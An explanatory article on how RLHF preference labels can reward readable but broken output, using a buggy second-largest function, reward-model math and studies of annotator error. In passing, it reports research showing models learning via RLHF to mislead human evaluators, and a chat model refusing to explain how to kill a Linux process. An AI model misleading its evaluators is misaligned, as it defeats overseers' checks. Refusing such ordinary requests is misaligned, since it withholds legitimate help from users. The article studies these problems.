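# When human preference labels reward readability over correct or effective output

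## What are preference labels, and how can they miss the objective?

A preference label records which of two outputs to the same request a person, called an annotator, judged better. Developers of language models (programs that generate text, including computer code) collect these labels in bulk and train their models on them. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many annotators are contractors, but chat products also collect preferences from their users.

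Preferences are most useful when a request has no right answer. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. He adds that people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves. But developers also collect preferences on requests that do have a right answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for. For these requests, and even more for requests for a program or a search query, the developer wants execution effectiveness, meaning that the output does its job when someone runs, follows or uses it.

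An annotator can tell at once how readable a text is (how easily a person takes it in), but needs longer to find out whether it works. Readability also differs from legibility, which is how easily a reader can check whether the output is correct. A paragraph of medical advice may be very readable but almost impossible for a layperson to check.

### From a choice to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and their training pipeline became the standard one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. Each pair of outputs in a ranking gave one preference label, so a single ranking yielded between six and 36 labels. Two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons.

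OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. In the published excerpt, which comes from the evaluation instructions, OpenAI lists "Writing in clear language" first among its examples of helpful behaviour and tells the contractors to mark down rambling. So a contractor who favoured the clearer output was often following the instructions. Favouring clarity is a problem only when it overrides something the developer wanted more.

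A preference label records little of the annotator's reasoning. Some labelling interfaces offer a tie and others force a choice on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" for training. A slight preference and an overwhelming one therefore produce the same record. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a real pair in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator chose the longer answer, which was also the correct one, but the label doesn't show whether the name, the full sentences or the caveat decided it.

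Preference data are judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The next step turns choices into scores. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that puts out a single number, and fit the result to the labels. This is the reward model. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs to the same request, then

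`P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))`

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen output scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so pairs that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the annotator account for most of the adjustment. The loss does not depend on whether the chosen output is correct.

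Then comes the policy, the model that produces the outputs. It generates answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (most often one called proximal policy optimisation, PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. The quantity it maximises is

`average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)`

where the divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on outputs resembling those it was fitted on, and a policy that wanders too far can pick up high scores for strange text. No person judges the outputs at this stage. The roughly 31,000 requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all.

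*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same labels, so an annotator's mistake affects the policy directly rather than through a reward model.

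### One request, two programs

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the model offers two candidates. One is a single line of Python:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

It sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second-last item. The other candidate walks through the list with two variables:

```python
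def second_largest(xs):
    best = second = None
    for x in xs:
        if best is None or x > best:
            best, second = x, best
        elif x != best and (second is None or x > second):
            second = x
    return second
```

An annotator with a minute to spare can easily follow the one-liner, which sorts the list and takes the second element from the end, much as the request describes. Trying it mentally on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives 4, which is right. The loop also gives 4 on this list, but its two conditions and simultaneous assignment make it harder to follow. Since the two programs appear to do the same thing, most programmers would understandably choose the shorter one.

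On the input [5, 5, 3], the one-liner sorts the list to [3, 5, 5] and returns 5. The loop returns 3, which is correct because the task asks for the second-largest distinct value. A unit test, a small program that runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one, catches the one-liner's error. The label from running the test (an execution label) therefore favors the loop, while the quick reader's preference label favors the one-liner.

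This mistake is easy to make. A benchmark for the Swift programming language by MacPaw, a software company, includes nearly the same task, but for the second-smallest value. One of its tests uses the list [1, 1], for which the right answer is that no such value exists. A line of code that sorts the list and takes the second element returns 1 instead. It also crashes on the empty list, and it passes four of the seven checks. Only 26% of the solutions that MacPaw collected for the task passed, but 27% did not compile, so repeated values cannot explain all of the failures.

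The one-liner is the easier of the two to check for anyone who thinks of repeated values, since tracing [5, 5, 3] through it takes seconds. But nothing on the page prompts a quick reader to think of them.

If 100 annotators compared such a pair and 70 picked the one-liner, a reward model fitted to these votes alone would score the one-liner higher by the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, in the policy that maximises the training objective for a given β, the odds of one output against another equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by exp(score difference / β). At β = 1, the odds of the one-liner go up by a factor of 2.3. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, so a starting model that wrote the correct loop ten times as often as the broken one-liner would, at that optimum, write the one-liner about 480 times as often as the loop. A 70–30 split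 among annotators can therefore turn into near-certainty in the policy. These figures are not a forecast, because actual training runs may not reach the optimum and an actual reward model has to fit many thousands of requests at once.

The example combines three claims that need different evidence: people value readability, people miss errors, and people choose a readable wrong output over a working one. Evidence for either of the first two does not establish the third. An annotator might like tidy code but reject it on seeing that it fails, or might miss the bug and pick the loop anyway because it looks thorough. Testing the third claim directly requires showing people a readable failure beside a less readable success and recording which they choose. The third claim is the strongest and has the least direct evidence.

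### What is wanted, what people approve and what training optimises

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards, whose names are useful for describing where the example went wrong. Each reward is a function that assigns a number to each pair of request and output.

| Reward | What it stands for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reward, `R*` | What the developer truly wants | 1 for the loop, 0 for the one-liner |
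| Human reward, `R_human` | What individual people with limited time approve | The quick reader approves both and likes the one-liner better |
| Proxy human reward, `R_train` | The cheap automatic score that training optimises | The one-liner leads by 0.85 |

The oracle reward usually requires several experts working without a time limit, which makes it too expensive for training at scale. Wen and colleagues could compute it for programming tasks by counting a program as correct only if it passed every unit test in the benchmark. The human reward is cheaper but less reliable, because people under load take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Asking a person at every training step would still cost too much, so training uses a proxy reward, typically from a reward model fitted to preference labels. This model inherits the weaknesses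 of the people who provided the labels.

In the human study by Wen and colleagues, people approve or reject one output at a time, whereas a preference label compares two. In a comparison, an annotator who believes both programs work has good reason to pick the tidier one, so a single missed bug is enough for style to decide the label.

`R_train` can differ from `R*` for two reasons. Annotators may approve or prefer output that fails, and the reward model may predict annotators' choices badly, perhaps because it has too little data. Ten thousand more votes on the pair of programs would reduce the second problem by making the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but the one-liner would still be wrong. Collecting more labels helps far more with random mistakes than with errors that follow a feature of the output, such as tidiness. Wen and colleagues tested experimentally how training affects the gap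 caused by annotators' errors.

### Objective mismatch is a different fault

A related idea has the confusingly similar name "objective mismatch". Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use the term for a disconnect inside the training pipeline. Developers fit a reward model to predict annotators' choices, train a policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the policy with separate tests. They tend to assume that success at one stage carries over to the next, but Lambert and Calandra object that nobody has proven this. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to plan. In that setting, a more accurate predictor can lead to worse control, because it can be accurate on average but inaccurate where the plan depends on it.

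A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that it puts in the same order as the annotators did. Lambert and Calandra give 60 to 75% as the usual ceiling. Theirs is a position paper that argues mostly from known failures, such as a chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later provided firmer support in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proving that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor basis for training. Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model that gives 0.501 to every good answer and 0.500 to every bad one is perfectly accurate but gives the policy almost no push toward good answers or away from bad ones. In their analysis, the minimum training time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes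 that minimum ten times as long. The proof covers an idealised form of training, but their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly using answers whose correctness or compliance they had checked, rather than people's preferences. Reward models with high scores tended to give good results when they picked the best of several finished answers. The scores were less reliable for RLHF. Results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so choosing the highest-scoring reward model did not guarantee a good policy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also cautions that high accuracy on familiar preference data need not mean a well-behaved policy.

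These problems can arise even when annotators make no mistakes. Malik and colleagues found the problem with checked answers, and the proof by Razin and colleagues allows the reward model to agree perfectly with the true reward. A developer could label every pair of programs by running them, fit a reward model that orders them all correctly, and still get a disappointing policy because the scores were too close together. Preference labels raise the reverse problem, in which training succeeds but the labels miss the objective. If the reward model predicts the annotators without error, the policy optimises it fully, and the same annotators do the final evaluation, all the measurements will agree even though the policy returns 5 for [5, 5, 3].

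## Why would an annotator prefer the output that reads better to the one that works?

An annotator who picks the broken one-liner may believe that it works, or may think the question is about style. Showing them the failed test on [5, 5, 3] and asking them to choose again can reveal which. If they switch to the loop, they had mistakenly believed the one-liner worked. If they still prefer the one-liner, they were using a different criterion from the developer's, and checking the code more carefully would not have changed their label.

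An annotator could prefer the more readable output for at least six reasons. The annotator reads the output but doesn't run it. Checking takes longer than the task allows. Text that is easy to read feels true, and confident wording hides errors. The question "which is better?" doesn't define "better". And some annotators have no stable preference, so they make up an answer on the spot. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from prose rather than programs.

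### Reading is not running

Any attentive reader can see some faults, such as a refusal to answer or an answer in the wrong format, but others appear only when somebody uses the output. Whether a search query finds the right page depends on what the search engine has indexed, and whether a command works depends on the software on the machine. Even a careful reader with unlimited time could misjudge these, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to judge them. The bug in the second-largest function is easier to catch because it is visible in the code.

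Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured which faults affect people's overall judgments. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency, meaning that the output misrepresents something in the request, lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that an effect would have been hard to detect.

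A refusal is obvious at a glance, while finding a factual error usually means looking something up. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The lower agreement probably explains part of the low regression weight on factual errors, because unreliable marks pull a weight towards zero. People may care more about the factual errors they notice than that weight suggests. The tasks also gave annotators nothing to run, so the study applies to programs only by analogy.

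### Under a minute and a half per pair

We can estimate how long annotators in this study spent on each pair of outputs from their pay. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for rating a pair's overall quality, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than 83 seconds. That includes reading the request, which for the summaries contained a whole news article. Workers who checked for errors received £0.60 a pair, which at the same hourly rate means they spent less than two minutes and 46 seconds on each. In that time they had to look for at least seven kinds of error in both responses and check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

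These workers were paying attention. When the researchers planted responses to a different request, annotators rated them below the genuine response over 97% of the time. But this check only catches people who click at random. Someone who reads both programs normally and misses the repeated-value bug would pass it. Piecework also discourages testing, since a worker who spent ten minutes trying out two programs for £0.30 would earn £1.80 an hour.

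De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse tracking to record what annotators read before choosing between two responses. Annotators re-read a response in about half of the trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the request. That habit could lead to the wrong choice in the second-largest example, where the correct answer depends on the word "distinct" in the request. Spending more time may not help. Annotators agreed more when they re-read but less when they took long over a pair, perhaps because difficult pairs take longer and divide people more.

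An annotator who misses a bug for lack of time has made a mistake, but spending only a minute on reading may be reasonable for what the task pays. Telling annotators to be more careful without paying them for the extra time is unlikely to help much.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many sources of this feeling, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these affects whether a statement is true. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause, and may attribute it to the content.

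Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, had an average effect of 0.49 in the 70 studies that Dechêne and colleagues pooled in 2010.

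If annotators judge outputs the way students judged statements in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement* (Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello, 2016), they need both the time to check and a reason to be accurate. The 113 students rated statements from 1 (surely false) to 7 (surely true), and had heard half of them earlier in the session. Some had to remember a string of eight characters while they judged. Separately, some were told to give their first intuition and others to be accurate. Familiar statements averaged 5.73 and new ones 4.28. The gap narrowed to 1.03 among students who had no string to remember and were told to be accurate, but neither condition alone reliably reduced it. A second experiment used colour contrast instead of repetition, and there the same combination reversed the effect, so that hard-to-read statements seemed truer.

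The link between ease of reading and perceived truth also depends on experience. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reports that Unkelbach replicated the contrast effect, then reversed it by training people on statements where the easily read ones tended to be false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that people unlearn the link more easily for colour contrast than for repetition. So trusting fluency may be a rule of thumb that people learn because it usually works. Tidy code may well contain fewer bugs when a careful programmer wrote it. The rule becomes unsafe once developers train a model to produce code that people like, because the model can learn to write tidy code without learning to avoid bugs.

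A different claim about fluency has replicated poorly. Alter and colleagues reported that people reason more accurately when a problem appears in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty makes them slow down. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* calls this finding difficult to replicate, and *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* cites five studies that failed to find or replicate such benefits. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, an awkward font lowered readers' motivation but did not change their comprehension or how often their minds wandered. These failures suggest that making outputs harder to read would not make annotators more careful, but they don't undermine the result on colour and truth.

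Judging a coloured sentence about a city is very different from judging a program, but some experiments come a little closer to what annotators do. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes one in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. In another, people who read instructions for an exercise or a recipe in an unclear font expected the exercise or recipe to take more time and skill. A reader might similarly assume that a neatly laid-out plan is easy to carry out because it is easy to read. No one in these experiments had to choose between a readable output that failed and another that worked.

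### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence directly in a second experiment. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, in simple words or in technical language, and compared the results with ordinary answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, marked the errors in them, and judged how assertive and complex they were. The three researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

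| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, but the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet crowdworkers trusted them less. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased. Their error rates for the two styles, 12.5% and 24.6%, would differ by only seven or eight outputs if the 300 outputs were spread evenly over the five styles. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger and appears in every style.

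Inconsistency with the request followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked it in 2.6% of the assertive outputs and the researchers in 19.3%. An annotator can catch an inconsistency by comparing two texts on the screen, without looking anything up, so the effort of outside research cannot explain all the missed errors.

An annotator's general impression of a response also seems to affect whether they see errors in it. When the researchers planted a response to the wrong request, annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a response and then see errors in the ones they dislike. If so, an annotator who already likes a program because it is tidy may look less hard for the bug.

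Annotators may not simply favour whatever is easiest to read. Complex wording slightly raised the quality ratings, and crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with complexity. Perhaps people care more about clear organisation than short words, or take expert vocabulary as a sign of competence. Across the outputs, rated quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since an answer may seem confident because it is good.

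They report preliminary evidence that training adds to the effect. Llama 2, whose training included RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

### What "better" means

For the overall ratings, Hosking and colleagues told annotators to use "whatever criteria you think are important" and to imagine how happy they would be with each response. An annotator who favoured clarity was following these instructions, just as OpenAI's contractors were following theirs.

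The workers who had checked for specific errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of workers who had only rated quality. The checklist had changed what people counted as a good answer, or at least what they had in mind when scoring. A developer has to decide which question matters before treating either set of scores as what people really want.

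Even when a criterion is named, annotators can interpret it differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

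An annotator may prefer the more readable program even when they know it has a bug. A programmer who wants a first draft may prefer a one-liner with one easily fixed bug to a correct loop that is harder to maintain. If the bug only affects lists with repeated values, someone whose lists never contain them loses nothing by choosing the shorter program. If the developer wanted code that passes every test as delivered, they should have said so in the instruction.

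Readability is also a sensible way to choose between equally accurate outputs. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared annotations by people with annotations by an AI system. They considered the two equally accurate, but significantly more of them preferred the AI overall (p = 0.033), citing its consistency, clarity and accessible formatting. But an annotator who misses a bug may think two outputs are equally correct when they aren't, and choose the faulty one because it reads better.

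### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether annotators always have a preference to report. In 1964 Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out and which can change with the wording or the occasion.

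The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a public AI training dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. Because they selected only inconsistent scores, these numbers don't measure how common such answers are.

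Four of the 44 cases involved a request for a specific product, such as a piece of writing or code, and the researchers attributed all four to constructed preferences. In one, a user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on planning a cookbook. The annotator scored this response 100 one time and 50 another. The researchers suggest that the advice could look like helpful anticipation or like a failure to follow instructions, depending on what the annotator had in mind.

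Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers scored each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests in simulated panels of five people.

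The 18.6% figure is best taken as approximate. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, and 17 is not exactly 18.6% of any whole number of requests. The inconsistency score compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, so an annotator who rates everything about privacy close to 100 looks consistent, while one who separates mild requests from serious ones may not. This could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

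They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Their argument applies most to value-laden or ambiguous judgments, and less to a choice between two programs when the annotator can see that one fails. Non-attitudes should mostly add random noise, which favours neither program. Constructed preferences are more likely to favour the readable output because a neat layout can stand out, although the study did not test this.

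### Which of these are mistakes?

The answer depends on what the annotator would do after seeing the output fail.

| Reason for the choice | Would seeing the failure change it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run the output | Usually | Run it and show the result |
| Had no time to check | Usually | Pay for the time, or do the checking separately |
| Took ease of reading for truth | Usually | Allow time and reward accuracy |
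| Trusted confident wording | Usually | Check the claims independently |
| Used a different criterion | Often not | State the criterion, or ask about each one separately |
| Had no stable preference | Unpredictable | Repeat some items and give unstable answers less weight |

Rewording the instruction won't help an annotator who believes the one-liner is correct, and overruling everyone who chose it would discard the views of people who knew about the bug and still wanted the shorter program. To tell these two groups apart, a developer could show the test results to a sample of annotators and let them choose again, although Hosking and colleagues' checklist effect suggests that seeing the results would itself make people give correctness more weight. Asking annotators to explain their original choices is less reliable, because in choice-blindness experiments, where the researcher secretly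 swaps what people picked, they often defend a choice they never made.

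## How do people's choices between programs compare with running the programs?

People's preferences are easiest to check for code, because anyone can run both programs and see which one works. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' judgments with test results on 660 pairs of short Python programs. Each pair contained a solution written by a person and a language model's attempt that had failed its tests. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks with enough tests to catch subtle bugs.

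Eighteen programmers judged the pairs. Three judged each pair, and the majority decided. Nearly all had more than two years' experience, and two thirds had a computer science degree. They each spent an average of 6.8 minutes on a pair, about five times as long as the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues spent on a pair of texts. The paper describes no special tool for running the programs, but the programmers' notes mention manual testing, so some may have run the code or traced it by hand.

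Liu and colleagues report that the programmers were 84.9% accurate, counting each pair without a clear verdict as half right. They also report the share of such pairs, so the table separates undecided pairs from wrong choices. It does so for correctness, for pairs in which one program was faster, and for pairs in which one was more secure.

| Property judged | Pairs | Chose the better program | No clear verdict | Chose the worse program |
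|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.3% |

The majority chose the failing program in about 38 of the 660 pairs and could not choose between the two programs in about 124 more. Experienced programmers who have several minutes to look for bugs seldom prefer broken code to working code.

Ordinary preference labels are probably less accurate than the majority vote of three programmers, because many come from a single annotator and a majority filters out some individual mistakes. When the majority reached a verdict on correctness, it was wrong 7% of the time. If the programmers' errors were independent, each programmer would have been wrong about 16% of the time. If they all made the same errors, each would have been wrong 7% of the time.

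Without a tie option, annotators would also have to pick a program in the 124 undecided pairs. The 84.9% figure is calculated as if they tossed a coin and got about half of these pairs right. But they may pick the tidier program instead. If the tidier program were the failing one in all 124 pairs, the share of wrong labels would rise from 5.7% to 24.5%.

### What the programmers missed

The mistakes that Liu and colleagues describe seem to come more from oversight than from a preference for tidy code. One task was to count the lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three programmers overlooked the word "lower-case". In another, they couldn't tell the programs apart because they hadn't considered an input of zero. The bug in the second-largest function is easy to miss for the same reasons.

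None of the programmers reported low confidence on any of the three properties, and they reported very high confidence on correctness 31.8% of the time. Discarding low-confidence labels would therefore have removed none of these errors.

People did worse on speed, choosing the slower program in about one pair in five. On security, they usually called the two programs equal. In one pair, all three people preferred a program that passed text to the operating system's command shell, where an attacker could insert a command. The safer program passed the same text as plain data. Running the programs on normal input would not have revealed the difference.

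Mistral Large 2, a language model from 2024, chose a simpler program over a faster one when acting as an automated judge. The simpler program's running time grows in proportion to its input n, while the faster one's grows with the square root of n. For an input of one million, the simpler program takes roughly a million steps and the faster one roughly a thousand. The model called the slower program "straightforward". This is a single example from a model, and both programs gave correct answers, so it is weak evidence about whether people would choose readable code that fails.

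### Comments can make wrong code look right

Liu and colleagues removed the comments from the programs in these comparisons. Comments are plain-language notes that the computer ignores, so they can make a program easier to read without making it work better. Removing them kept the comparison focused on the code, but also removed one of the main ways a faulty program can look convincing.

The researchers tested how comments affected two automated judges that they had trained on code without any. When they put the comments back, one judge's accuracy at picking the correct program fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and the other's fell from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suspect that good-looking comments made faulty code seem more credible. Training on commented code didn't reliably solve the problem, as one judge then reached 60.5% on commented programs but the other reached only 52.1%. The paper reports no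 equivalent test on people.

The study also differs from ordinary labelling in that the programmers judged specific properties such as correctness, whereas annotators often have to say which output is better overall. For a separate set of tasks, Liu and colleagues did ask the programmers which of two programs they would use, and kept 145 pairs on which the three annotators did not conflict. They scored automated judges against these choices, but did not report how often the preferred program passed its tests. Nearly half of the 309 tasks they started from belonged to BigCodeBench-Hard, part of a benchmark that scores programs by running them, so at least some of these choices should be easy to check.

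### Seeing the program run

If people miss bugs because they only read the code, showing them the running program should help. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website that does this. A visitor asks for a program, two anonymous language models each write one, and the site runs both before the visitor votes. Visitors can click through the web page or game, edit the code and run it again. They can also vote for a tie or say that both programs are bad.

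The site collected about 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers analysed 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which code had run. Visitors were unpaid, and 15 volunteers with programming experience also voted. People could take as long as they liked, but 72% of the recorded sessions in which they tried out a program lasted 30 seconds or less.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. In their main example, two models wrote programs for a photo gallery. The code for both looked reasonable, but only one produced a working, attractive grid of pictures. The example is persuasive, but the researchers did not ask people to vote on the same programs with and without seeing them run, so their study doesn't show how many votes would have changed.

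Thirteen of 15 AI judges matched visitors' votes more often when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. One of the two exceptions, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The visitors had also seen the programs run, so the results gave the judges some of the same information. The improvement suggests that visitors based their votes partly on what happened on screen, but it doesn't show that they chose the correct program.

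The visitors' votes agree well with expert opinion. Two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the pairs again without seeing the original votes. They had to run all the code and decide within ten minutes. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%).

The paper compares rankings of models but doesn't compare individual votes with tests. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the ranking from BigCodeArena's votes correlated at 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, which uses tests. It correlated at 0.68 with the ranking from coding votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the models' written answers. With at most ten models to rank, the difference between the two correlations could be chance. The tasks also differed, since BigCodeBench covers only Python and over a third of BigCodeArena's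 requests were for web design.

Running a program can also lead people to judge it by its appearance. One visitor asked for an event planner and first checked that its form accepted a date, a time and a link. The visitor then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. This was a reasonable request, since appearance matters for a web page. But a page can look finished and still fail on an unusual input, and half a minute of clicking may not reveal the failure.

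### Why programmers value code that fails

Programmers may reasonably like code that fails its tests if they plan to edit it. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), 49 experienced programmers rated the value of generated code. They were very likely to rate code highly if it passed its tests, but they often valued failing code too. The effort needed to edit and adapt the code also affected how much they valued it. The paper proposes a score that combines test results with similarity measures, so that a failing program can earn partial credit.

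In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured whether the suggestions people used helped them finish their work. They gave 243 participants, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. Participants could run their code and check it against tests. Some worked alone, while the others had one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and treated these actions as signs of preference.

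Participants accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. People working alone took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with either the autocomplete or the chat version of the larger model were 64 seconds faster, while those with the smaller model were 10 seconds slower. Neither the difference in acceptance rates nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for chat alone, where people with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7%) but copied code from slightly fewer of its messages.

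Mozannar and colleagues conclude that these signs of preference do not track performance. They explain the mismatch by two problems unrelated to readability. Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat answers took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5.

Programmers may accept a suggestion without liking it. Some accept one to see it properly formatted in the editor and then delete it, so the researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Programmers kept suggestions from CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the time savings. Whether people kept a suggestion seems to have been a better guide to its usefulness than whether they first accepted it.

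### How much clarity counts

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (March 2026), Mittal, Shar and colleagues examined which qualities programmers favour, using about 500 choices made during everyday work in each of three settings. In code completion, a programmer picks one of two suggestions to insert into a file. In chat, the programmer chooses between two answers to a coding question. In instructed editing, the programmer highlights some code, describes a change and chooses between two edited versions. The programmers had no fixed time limit, and the researchers did not check the choices against tests. In code completion, people choose before the code enters their file, so they probably judge mostly by reading.

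The researchers asked 13 automated judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to predict the programmers' choices. The best scores were 68.1% in completion, 67.4% in chat and 56.1% in editing, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures leave out pairs on which a judge changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two programs. On the paper's stricter measure, which appears to count those pairs as errors, the best scores were 60.8%, 57.6% and 47.0%. Newer models may do better.

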